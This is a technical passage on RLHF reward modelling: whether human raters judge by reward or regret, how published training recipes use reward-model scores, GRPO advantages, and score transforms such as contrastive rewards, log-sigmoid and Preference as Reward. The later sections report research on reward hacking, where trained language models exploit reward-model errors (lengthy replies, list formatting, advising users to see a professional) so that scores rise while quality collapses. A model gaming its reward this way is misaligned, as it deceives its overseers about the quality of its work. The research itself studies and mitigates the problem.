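Knox and colleagues also tested what happens when a learner assumes the wrong model, using simulated raters on 100 grids. Learning with each model worked best when the raters followed that model. Of the two mismatches, assuming regret when raters judged by partial return gave worse results. A developer who wants the theoretical benefits of regret therefore has a reason to make sure that raters judge by it.

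### Showing, training and asking

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how raters turn a known reward into a choice. They reused the delivery task to compare three kinds of intervention, trying to get some groups to choose by partial return and others by regret. The 2026 revision of their paper added two follow-up experiments.

In the first intervention, the screen displayed numbers beside each segment. One group of 39 raters saw the partial return, labelled "score". Another group of 43 saw the regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and the two best possible scores it was the difference between. A control group of 42 saw only the segments. A second stage of data collection added 25, 22 and 8 raters respectively. All raters answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. Developers couldn't show these numbers in ordinary data collection,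 because they don't know the reward function, but the intervention tests whether raters can be influenced at all.

The second intervention trained raters to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", which gives the same ranking as regret when two segments share a starting state. Raters practised on example pairs with feedback, and the instructions warned them against using the other standard. They then compared 50 pairs each, with no numbers on the screen. The wording of the question also changed, for instance to "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment measures the combined effect of training and wording.

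In a follow-up, raters received the same training with the van but then judged a spaceship travelling to Earth, with different rewards and hazards.

The simplest intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers had voted on the wording themselves. Another follow-up added the tunnels with random exits described earlier. Its question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to encourage raters to judge by change in expected return.

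The table gives the percentage of answers that match the target model if it always picks the segment with the better number.

| Intervention | Target model | Raters per group | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the number | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
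| Train | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train, then change the task | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train, then change the task | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
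| Change the question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 and 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing people the number and training them both had clear effects. The size of the effect of showing the number is uncertain, because the groups compared different mixtures of pairs. Pairs from the second stage, in which one segment ended the task and the other didn't, made up 46% of the data for the partial-return group and 41% for the regret group, but only 21% for the control group. The training experiment doesn't have this problem, since every group judged the same 500 pairs.

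Each model fitted the answers of the group trained for it better than those of the other groups. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the interventions therefore did more than teach raters the rewards better, because a better grasp of the rewards should have made one group's answers fit both models best.

Training for partial return carried over to the spaceship, but training for regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that calculating regret and then learning a second task tired the raters. On scales from 1 to 7, raters trained for regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained for partial return. They rated their ability to work out the number at 4.6, compared with 6.0. The researchers also point out that the control group already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. That explanation is less convincing,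 because 73% is well short of the 86% that partial-return training achieved.

Changing the question moved raters about ten points towards partial return but did not measurably move them towards regret. With the tunnels, neither question significantly increased agreement with its target model. The question about where raters would prefer to start made their answers significantly more probable under the regret model, although the researchers had written it for a different model. They had mispredicted the wording's effect despite knowing the task and the models well.

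These experiments are small, and their significance tests treat each comparison, rather than each person, as an independent observation. Ten raters who make 50 comparisons each are closer to ten observations than to 500, so one or two unusual people could have produced some of the differences. Exclusions were also uneven in the training experiment, where the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the experiment on wording, they removed 33 of 60. They stopped at nine raters per group because they hadn't found a tenth for the regret question who passed the test, and the pool of recruits might have changed if they had kept looking.

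Better conformity to a preference model usually led to better learned rewards, but there were exceptions. Training raters to follow the partial return model made their answers fit it more closely, yet the rewards learned from those answers often produced poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues again attribute this to the undetermined constant. Adding 50 simulated comparisons in which one van reached the destination early improved the results. In the spaceship experiment, the rewards learned for regret improved even though the raters' answers did not fit the regret model any better.

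### What raters do without instructions

The control groups show how people answered when the researchers weren't trying to influence them. In all four control groups without tunnels, regret matched 7 to 15 percentage points more of the answers than partial return did.

The experiment that displayed numbers may not be independent of the 2022 study, because its control group may be the same people. Both the control group and the 2022 dataset have 50 raters over the two stages and 375 second-stage comparisons. While practising, the control group also saw the "opportunity cost" of its own driving on the screen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they taught these raters by the 2022 procedure, so the original raters may have had the same hint that regret mattered.

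The control group in the training experiment had no such hint. During practice, these raters saw only the "score so far" (the partial return), yet regret matched 68.8% of their answers and partial return matched only 53.7%. This is the best evidence in either study that people look ahead without prompting. Trained raters also found regret more reasonable. They rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 6.3 for those trained for regret and 4.2 for those trained for partial return.

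Only the tunnel experiment could show whether raters reward good decisions or good luck. In its control group, change in expected return matched 67.8% of answers and regret matched 65.9%. With ten raters, a difference of about two percentage points doesn't favour either account, and people may well reward both to some extent.

### Feedback from a teacher

The delivery studies assume that a rater judges a segment by a fixed standard. Earlier research on interactive training suggests that the standard can change. In this kind of training, a person watches an agent learn and gives it numerical feedback as it acts. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) found that people's feedback depended on the agent's current policy as well as on the action they were judging.

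A good teacher has reasons to behave like this. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes trainers who praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticise it once the agent can do better. An advantage relative to the current policy changes in the same way. In the laptop example, asking about the screen has an action value of 5 and guessing has a value of 3. Suppose a third reply, suggesting that the user check the charger, has a value of 4, and that the assistant always follows up as well as possible.

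| Reply | Advantage if the assistant always guesses | Advantage if it always asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the screen | +2 | 0 |
| Check the charger | +1 | −1 |
| Guess the battery | 0 | −2 |

The charger reply earns praise at first and criticism later, although the reply is the same. Once the assistant always asks, its policy is optimal, so the numbers in the last column are the optimal advantages.

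MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm around this, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), a policy-gradient method that uses the trainer's number in place of the advantage. They proved that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, and used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. A learner that treats the same numbers as fixed rewards can go wrong. As the assistant comes to ask regularly, feedback for asking falls from +2 to 0, and the learner may lower its estimate of how worthwhile asking is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep neural networks, warns that methods that ignore how trainers give feedback can make an agent forget what it has learned.

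That paper describes feedback a little differently, as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the policy the trainer wants. If trainers judged behaviour against an ideal policy, their feedback would be closer to the optimal advantage from the start, and they would have no reason to praise the charger reply. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether the trainer gives feedback on reward, advantage or the policy itself, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

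Pairwise comparisons remove much of this problem. A rater who compares two replies to the same message measures both against the same current policy, so the policy's average performance cancels, as a prompt offset does. Asking scores 1 higher than the charger reply in both columns of the table. The comparison still depends on how well the rater expects the assistant to follow up, which is what the dispute between optimal advantage and policy-dependent regret is about. The 2017 result gives some reason to take that dispute seriously, but it concerns numbers that people gave while teaching, and raters who compare finished transcripts may not think of themselves as teachers.

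### Labels as survey answers

Raters of language models sometimes think of themselves as teachers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024, 2025), which found that people often change their answers when they believe an AI system will learn from those answers. Some override their own judgement to teach the system a norm they consider desirable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues, in which annotators had wide discretion to interpret principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often interpreted them differently.

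D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) conclude that preference labels are survey measurements. On this view, a rater's answer depends on the question, the instructions and what the rater thinks the answer is for, as in an opinion poll, as well as on any stable preference the rater already had. More raters would reduce random error but not any effect of the wording, because every rater answers the same question.

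Pooling answers to different questions can be worse because it mixes standards, as described earlier. If half the raters in the laptop example answered the question about immediate outcomes and half answered the one about decision-making, their equal and opposite preferences would cancel out.

A developer who keeps the two sets of answers separate can learn more from both than from either alone. The first set shows that guessing has an immediate reward 2 higher than asking, and the second shows that asking has an advantage 2 higher than guessing. The future reward after asking must therefore be 4 higher, which is the difference between the best second replies, worth 5 and 1. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting such datasets deliberately. In their lottery example, raters who judge by partial return reveal that winning is better than losing, and raters who judge by regret reveal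 that buying a ticket is a mistake. However, the laptop calculation assumes that raters judge exactly as instructed, and in the delivery task the wording only partly shifted their judgements towards the intended criterion.

On the survey view, whether a score is a reward or an advantage may depend on the question, the instructions and the group of people making the comparisons. A developer can influence the answer, but would have to test the wording first.

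### From a van to a chatbot

None of these experiments asked people to judge text or dialogue. In a talk titled *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox called the claim that language-model annotators judge by regret "our hypothesis". The gridworld results make it plausible, because they show that people can consider what follows a short segment and often do so unprompted. Several features of the delivery task made looking ahead easier than it would be in a conversation.

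People rating the van's behaviour could see the destination and count the moves to it, whereas people rating a chatbot's reply have to imagine what the user will write next and how the assistant will answer. The delivery raters had also driven the van on the same map, and researchers had excluded most of those who misunderstood the rules. In the 2022 study, only 35% of the recruits remained. The instructions also told the delivery raters to care about the total profit, but chatbot raters have no agreed total to maximise. That instruction may itself have encouraged the delivery raters to think about the whole journey.

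Teaching raters the reward lets researchers calculate what each model predicts, but it also prevents them from studying what people value. The delivery study can show how raters use a reward they have learned, but not whether people think a cautious answer is better than a direct one, or how much they care about style. Two chatbot raters may disagree because they want different things, or because they want the same thing but differ in how far they look ahead. Raters in the van experiments were much less likely to disagree about what they wanted, because they had been taught the reward.

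Whether raters judge by reward or regret matters only if the conversation continues after the reply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say training pipelines do not yet widely use such conversations.

A study based on the laptop example could separate the accounts for text. Researchers could teach raters what each outcome is worth, as they did with the van, then tell one group that the conversation ends after the assistant's first reply and another that the user will answer. Raters who judge by immediate reward should prefer the guess in both groups. Raters who judge by regret should prefer the guess about 88% of the time if told the conversation ends there, and the question about 88% of the time if told it continues. Both groups would read the same two replies, so style or length could not explain a difference between the groups' preferences.

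## How published training recipes use the score

Developers' papers offer some evidence about the people who rate chatbots. In them, developers describe what raters compared, what instructions raters had and how training used the resulting scores. They call the score a reward, but some of their remarks fit the preference-score reading better.

### What raters compared

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on a broad mix of customer requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot on comparisons that crowdworkers made while talking to it.

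| | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Best of four continuations or summaries | Ranking of four to nine responses | Better of two responses at each turn of a live conversation |
| Standard | Positive or descriptive style, or quality of the summary | Helpfulness before truthfulness and harmlessness | More helpful and honest, or more harmful when the rater was attacking the model |
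| Earlier turns in the prompt | None | In some chat prompts | Yes, after the first turn |
| Centring and scaling | Mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples | Human-written answers average 0 | None |
| KL penalty β | Fixed, or adjusted to reach a target KL | 0.02 | 0.001 |

All three teams used PPO, gave the policy the score once, at the end of a single response, and did not discount across tokens.

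Anthropic's procedure gave raters the most reason to look ahead. Whichever response a rater chose became part of the conversation, and the rater then had to write the next message. In the laptop example, a rater who picked the question about the screen would go on to answer it. But Anthropic instructed raters only to choose the more helpful and honest response and largely left them to decide what that meant, so they could have judged a response on its own or by its effect on the rest of the conversation.

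OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations counted asking for clarification as helpful when a request is too confusing. A clarifying question is useful only if the user answers it, so a rater who followed this advice would be crediting the question for its effect on a later turn. However, OpenAI used different priorities when it collected the training labels, and only 8.4% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset were chat. The company also stopped asking raters whether a response was potentially harmful, because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the response. Some consequences of a reply may be nearly impossible for raters to foresee, even if others are easy.

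*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes two kinds of reward model that DeepMind trained for its chatbot Sparrow. One learned from comparisons between candidate responses. The other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a particular rule at any point in the dialogue. That estimate has a fixed zero, unlike a score fitted to comparisons. Adding it up over turns would still give a poor reward, because a rule broken in the first reply would count against the model again after every later reply.

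Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) made use of how strongly raters preferred one response. According to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), Meta fitted separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) writes out the modified loss for a comparison as

−ln logistic(score of preferred − score of rejected − α × margin)

where the margin is larger for stronger preferences and α is a constant. If the scores are 2 and 1 and α × margin is 1, the loss is 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. *Llama 2* reports that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were easy to tell apart. With a margin, the gap between scores no longer gives the log odds of a rater's choice. The prompt offset remains undetermined, since it still cancels in the subtraction.

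The other two chatbot teams also collected information about preference strength but made little use of it when fitting their reward models. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Ouyang and colleagues had raters score each response's quality from 1 to 7 before ranking it, but the loss used only the rankings. Such ratings could have helped put the reward model's scores for different prompts on a common scale, provided raters applied the same standard to every prompt.

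### Where the zero goes

In some runs, the 2019 team kept collecting comparisons during reinforcement learning and refitted the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random last layer. Each refit could change the scale of the scores, which would have the same effect as changing β. The team kept the scale consistent by normalising the scores to mean 0 and variance 1.

OpenAI later shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. This has no such effect because, as explained earlier, subtracting a constant leaves the KL-penalised optimum unchanged when training uses one response per prompt. The shift is also the same for every prompt, so the human-written answer to one prompt could still score 3 and the answer to another −3, even though neither was better than the other.

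Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, and subtracted the mean only when comparing different reward models. They explain that a score's absolute value has no meaning, which is the preference-score reading. They say they had "no good reason" to use the score directly, and did so for simplicity because earlier work had. They suggest that penalising bad responses more heavily might improve the model's worst behaviour.

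These choices matter little when each training episode ends after one response, but they would matter if a developer summed scores over a conversation. The first two conventions set zero at the average score for the reference model or for human writers. A policy better than that average would score above zero on a typical turn, so it could raise its total by prolonging the conversation. If scores were exact optimal advantages, the best response at each turn would score zero, so an extra turn could never raise the total.

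### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Learned reward models now supply only part of the training signal. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert associates RLHF and related methods mainly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. For answers that a program can check, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that returns 1 if generated code passes all its hidden tests and 0 otherwise. Offsets are not a concern with this reward, because 0 means failure on every prompt.

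*GRAM-R²* (2025), a paper on general-purpose reward models, lists three uses for them. A developer can rank several sampled responses and greedily keep the best, use the scores as the signal for reinforcement learning, typically with PPO, or fine-tune the reward model further for a particular task. Wu and colleagues describe a similar role for learned reward models in image generation, where the models rate how attractive a picture is.

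These are general accounts of the field, so they are weaker evidence about practice than a developer's description of its own training run. They show that learned scores are still in use. They don't include the instructions given to recent raters, and without those we can't tell whether the raters judged immediate quality or later consequences.

### How group-based methods turn scores into advantages

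GRPO, the method that uses the average score of a group of responses as its baseline, is popular for training with verifiable rewards, and it works equally well with a reward model's scores. Wu and colleagues explain that after subtracting the group's mean it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

group advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model samples four replies to the laptop complaint, and the reward model scores them 4, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1.5. The squared differences from the mean add up to 9, so the variance is 9 / 4 = 2.25 and the standard deviation is 1.5.

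| Reply | Score | Score minus group mean | Group advantage | Score minus best available score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | −0.5 | −0.33 | −3 |
| Third | 1 | −0.5 | −0.33 | −3 |
| Fourth | 0 | −1.5 | −1.00 | −4 |

Training makes the first reply more likely and the others less likely. Every token in a reply receives the same group advantage. According to Wu and colleagues, removing PPO's value network roughly halves the memory and computation. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, so the penalty affects the advantages, while GRPO adds it to the objective as a separate term.

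The last column assumes that the first reply is the best one available. If the scores measure reward and the conversation ends after this reply, that column contains the optimal advantages. The optimal advantage compares a reply with the best possible one, whereas the group advantage compares it with a sample of what the current policy produces, so the group advantage changes as the policy improves. A reply with a score of 4 would always have an optimal advantage of zero, but its group advantage would be only 0.58 if a later group scored 4, 4, 4 and 0. If all four replies scored 4, every group advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

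Subtracting the mean removes the prompt offset. If a developer used the last column in GRPO instead of the scores, the mean would be −2.5 and the group advantages would be the same. As with PPO, the use of advantages in training is therefore no evidence of what the reward model's output represents.

The group mean includes the reply's own score. The first reply scores 3.33 above the average of the other three, which is 0.67, but only 2.5 above the group mean. With four replies, every difference from the mean is three quarters of what it would be if the mean left out the reply's own score. This affects the size of the updates but not their direction.

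Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Scores of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 give the same group advantages as 4, 1, 1 and 0. Division would correct the distortion in the earlier example of coding and poetry prompts, where noisier judgements of poems shrank the score gap. But it would also remove real differences in importance. Choosing between two almost identical poems could then change the policy as much as correcting a dangerous medical answer.

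The same GRPO code can still encourage opposite replies, depending on the standard raters applied in their comparisons. Suppose a group contains two replies that ask about the laptop's screen and two that guess the battery. If raters judged by immediate reward, the scores are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the group advantages are −1 for asking and +1 for guessing. If they judged by optimal advantage, the scores are 0, 0, −2 and −2, and the group advantages are +1 for asking and −1 for guessing.

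### A discount factor of zero

Knox and colleagues use this contrast to reinterpret the published training recipes for assistants that reply several times in a conversation, such as ChatGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's chatbot. Developers fit a score to comparisons of single replies, then train the model to produce a high-scoring reply to the conversation so far, without counting anything that comes later.

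If the score is a reward, the best reply also depends on the value of the conversation after the user's answer, multiplied by the discount factor γ. Training on the score alone drops that term, which in general is correct only if γ is 0. In the laptop example, an assistant trained this way would guess. Knox and colleagues object that the developers never explain this choice, and that rewards in multi-step tasks are normally meant to be added up. Comparisons of single replies don't determine γ either.

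If the score is an optimal advantage, the difficulty disappears because the raters have already taken later turns into account. The developer can then ignore those turns during training, and the laptop assistant would ask about the screen.

In Bai and colleagues' training, the policy wrote only one response, at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. The discount factor was therefore in effect 0 across turns, although they report a factor of 1 and describe a full conversation as one trajectory in which each response is a time step.

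### Searching for a reply one token at a time

The actions PPO optimises over are the tokens of a single reply, and only the finished reply earns a score. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the policy that maximises the undiscounted total over tokens is therefore the one that produces the highest-scoring reply. Optimising over a long series of tokens is thus compatible with choosing a reply greedily, which is why Knox and colleagues regard token-by-token training as a way of searching for a good reply. It would work the same way if the score were an optimal advantage.

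Discounting across tokens would distort the search by making a reply's value depend on its length. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a score of 2 after 100 tokens has a discounted value of 0.73, while a score of 1 after 10 tokens has a value of 0.90, so the shorter reply ranks higher despite its lower score. Subtracting 3 from both scores would change these values to −0.37 and −1.81, and the longer reply would rank higher. The ranking would therefore depend on a constant that the comparisons do not determine. A discount factor of 1 per token avoids this.

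A developer can also search without reinforcement learning, by sampling many replies and keeping the highest-scoring one. Sparrow generated eight responses and showed users the one its reward models ranked highest. Bai and colleagues tried this with up to 64 samples per prompt. They roughly estimated that their PPO-trained models did about as well as, or better than, the best of 64 samples from the original model. For much of training, the score also rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, and they suggested that PPO might be changing the policy in much the same way as picking the best of several samples. Both findings fit the view of PPO as a search, although they come from one team and the comparison was informal.

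### Weighing the argument

Knox and colleagues consider it unjustified to assume that raters judge by partial return and that γ is 0, but they point out that RLHF has produced some of the most capable language models with both assumptions. In the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox suggested that this works because annotators judge by regret and engineers unknowingly apply the method that suits such judgements.

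The success of RLHF can't confirm this, because the algorithm is the same under either reading. If raters judge by immediate reward and most of a reply's value is immediate, training on one reply at a time will also produce a good chatbot. The preference-score reading explains the success too, since single-reply training needs only the differences between replies to the same prompt. The readings predict different behavior in cases such as the laptop complaint, where the best reply helps only later. If raters judge by optimal advantage, models trained on single replies should already ask useful questions at the right moments. General popularity or high scores on ordinary requests would not test this prediction.

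Under this reinterpretation, developers no longer need to choose a discount factor, but they must assume that raters correctly predict how the user and the assistant will continue the conversation and give the future the right weight. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from gridworlds, where people could see the destination.

Developers may also ignore later turns for a practical reason, even if they accept that those turns matter. Training over a whole conversation requires a person or a model to play the user, which makes it more expensive than training on single replies. Bai and colleagues mention that a language model trained to imitate people could write the human side, but this adds a second model whose mistakes could distort the first model's training.

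That shortcut can cause problems whichever interpretation is right. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's scores during training overestimated how often crowdworkers would prefer the trained model. A significant part of the error came from a difference in the conversations. In training, the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had written, while in the crowdworkers' tests each model wrote the assistant's side from the start. A model's performance on isolated replies was therefore not a reliable guide to its performance in conversations it helped to shape.

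Calling the training greedy is an approximation, because the KL penalty also favours replies that were already likely under the reference model. In the 2019 experiments with writing style, raters judged only the style, and the researchers deliberately relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so they did not want the highest-scoring text. By contrast, Bai and colleagues used a penalty so small that they thought it might be unnecessary. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so at β = 0.001 the penalty usually lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. A gap of 0.1 between two responses corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5%, compared with 50% for equal scores.

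With a larger penalty, the optimal advantage isn't quite the right quantity for a conversation either. A policy that incurs a KL penalty at every turn should account for later penalties when choosing its first reply, but the optimal advantage assumes that later choices are the best possible without any penalty. The difference shrinks as β becomes smaller.

For tasks that end after one response, the score does not need to be reinterpreted, because reward and optimal advantage differ only by an offset that depends only on the prompt. All of the 2019 experiments are tasks of this kind, as are many of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues collected. Knox and colleagues' argument matters most for the dialogue systems, where maximising the immediate score could make conversations worse if the score were a reward.

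### Why the choice of reading still matters

Knox asked in the talk why anyone should care what the score represents if the algorithm doesn't change, and he gave two answers. The first concerns comparisons of segments with more than one reply. The second, which he called a "scientific act of faith", is that a clearer understanding of the algorithms will be useful later.

Suppose raters compare two complete laptop conversations that both open with the question about the screen. In one, the assistant then gives the best second reply, which has a reward of 5. In the other, it handles the user's answer badly, and the reward is 1. If the developer assumes partial return with a discount factor of 0, only the first reply in each conversation counts. Both conversations have a partial return of 0, so the model predicts an even split, however bad the second reply is. Under the regret model, the conversations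 have regrets of 0 and 4, so raters should prefer the first 98% of the time. Fitting the advantages would assign the fault to the second reply.

The choice of reading also matters to a developer who wants a reward function for training beyond single replies. Knox and colleagues argue that such a function might still apply if users began to respond differently, and that it would let a model learn from the long-term results of its replies. An optimal advantage function is less suitable because it already has one set of expected consequences built in. But recovering the underlying reward from regret-based choices is still an open problem for language models.

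Treating the existing score as that reward function would be much easier, since it is already named a reward in the code. A developer could extend training from one reply to ten and add up the scores. The safety of doing this depends on the offsets, which the published centring methods do not determine separately for each prompt.

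## Language-model experiments that transform the score before reinforcement learning

Several teams have changed a reward model's scores before reinforcement learning, without collecting new comparisons, to see how this affects the trained language model. As shown earlier, subtracting a constant from all the scores for one prompt leaves the KL-penalised optimum unchanged, so any gain from that change must come from how training proceeds.

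### Subtracting the scores of baseline replies

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled k replies to each prompt from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. They then trained on

contrastive reward = score − average score of the k baseline replies

Suppose the reward model gives the question about the laptop's screen a score of 3 and the battery guess a score of 1, and the baseline replies average 1. The contrastive rewards are then 2 and 0. If every score for this prompt were 5 higher, including those of the baseline replies, the contrastive rewards would still be 2 and 0.

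Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, summaries of Reddit posts and a safety dataset. GPT-4 compared the results with those of ordinary PPO, and three people settled the cases where GPT-4 was inconsistent or declared a tie. With five baseline replies, the contrastive version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 18 percentage points on harmlessness, 28 on summaries and 6 on the safety data. For helpfulness, they report a lead of 23 points in one table and 18.5 in another, and their percentages for summaries add up to 103. A separate reward model used as a judge gave smaller margins on dialogue and safety, with win rates of 54.4% and 51.8%.

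One baseline reply removes a prompt's offset as completely as five do, but with only one, the lead was just about 3 points for both helpfulness and summaries. More replies give a steadier estimate of the typical score, so these results fit the explanation that a good baseline makes training less noisy. The harmlessness results fit it less well, because one reply was enough for a lead of 16 points.

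Shen and colleagues also rescaled the contrastive reward, multiplying it by the running average of the raw score divided by the running average of the contrastive reward. If those averages are 2 and 0.5, the factor is 4. The subtraction removes any constant added to every raw score, but the constant still changes this factor. Adding 6, for example, raises the factor to 16, which has the same effect on the optimum as cutting β to a quarter.

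### A log-sigmoid centred on a reference reply

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, started from a different goal. They call a reply good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference reply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is logistic(score − reference score). They wanted the policy to produce replies in proportion to

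reference policy's probability × (probability that the reply is good)^(1/β)

The KL-penalised optimum has this form if training uses the logarithm of that probability:

transformed score = ln logistic(score − reference score)

With a reference score of 1, the laptop scores of 3 and 1 become −0.13 and −0.69. If both replies start equally likely and β is 1, the optimal probability of asking about the screen is 88% with the raw scores and 64% with the transformed ones.

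The transform most affects replies that are already good. Suppose raters prefer one reply to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second reply relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01.

A curved transform makes sense only if the developer first removes the prompt offset. The table shows the gap between the two laptop replies before and after adding 5 to every score for the prompt, including the reference score.

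| Score used in training | Original gap | Gap after adding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2 | 2 |
| Score minus reference | 2 | 2 |
| Log-sigmoid without a reference | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Log-sigmoid with a reference | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Without a reference, a constant that no comparison could determine decides whether the policy learns anything from this prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with PPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness fitted to Anthropic's comparisons. For helpfulness, the reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's replies. For harmlessness, it was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". Two judges, a larger reward model trained on the same data and a larger PaLM 2 model, both preferred the models trained on transformed scores at every KL divergence tested. Those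 models also relied less on easy ways to earn high scores, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

When Wang and colleagues tested the two halves of the transform separately on the helpfulness task, centring made no difference to performance, as theory predicts, and the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw score. Shen and colleagues did find gains from subtraction, which suggests that its benefit depends on the rest of the training setup. The combined method's gain comes from flattening high scores at a sensible point for each prompt. Wang and colleagues say this might help because people may care little about further improvements to a good reply, or because the reward model probably can't detect those improvements reliably. Their experiment doesn't separate these two reasons, so it is a reason not to treat a very high score as a very large reward, but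 it doesn't show what the score measures.

The transform also changes the effect of adding two scores. Suppose one reply beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores, measured from the reference, have almost the same sum. The transformed scores favour the balanced reply by about 1.8 to 1 at β = 1, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. The product is the probability of beating the reference on both qualities only if raters' judgements of the two are independent. The method also worked better than a weighted sum of raw scores when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several sampled replies. With only one reward model, the transform would not have changed which reply was picked, because it preserves the order of the scores.

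### A probability as the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, dropped the logarithm:

training reward = logistic(score − reference score)

The laptop replies then receive rewards of 0.88 and 0.50, the reward model's estimates of the probability that a rater would prefer each reply to the reference. Fu and colleagues call the method Preference as Reward (PAR) and usually average the reward over ten reference replies, although one was enough for good results. Of all these methods, PAR comes closest to treating the reward model's output as a preference score during training.

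They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons. The table shows some of their results after one pass through the data. The win rate is measured against the model before reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and is adjusted for length. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn test conversations, which the same judge graded out of 10.

| Score used in training | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
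|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid with a reference | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

When the model was trained on raw scores, the score kept rising while the win rate fell almost to zero, so PAR's main benefit here was preventing this collapse. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum did nearly as well as PAR, although it doesn't remove offsets that differ between prompts and its result isn't a probability. It mainly shrinks the scores, which has much the same effect as raising β. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1, or capping the score at 5, also improved the win rate. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting how much the policy exploits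 the reward model's errors. Prompt-specific centring also helped, since centred versions of the curved transforms beat the uncentred ones.

The comparison with the log-sigmoid is less decisive than it appears in the table, because the main runs used a β of 0.005, and transforms that compress the scores by different amounts need different values of β to be compared fairly. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by trying several values of β and comparing models at similar KL divergences.

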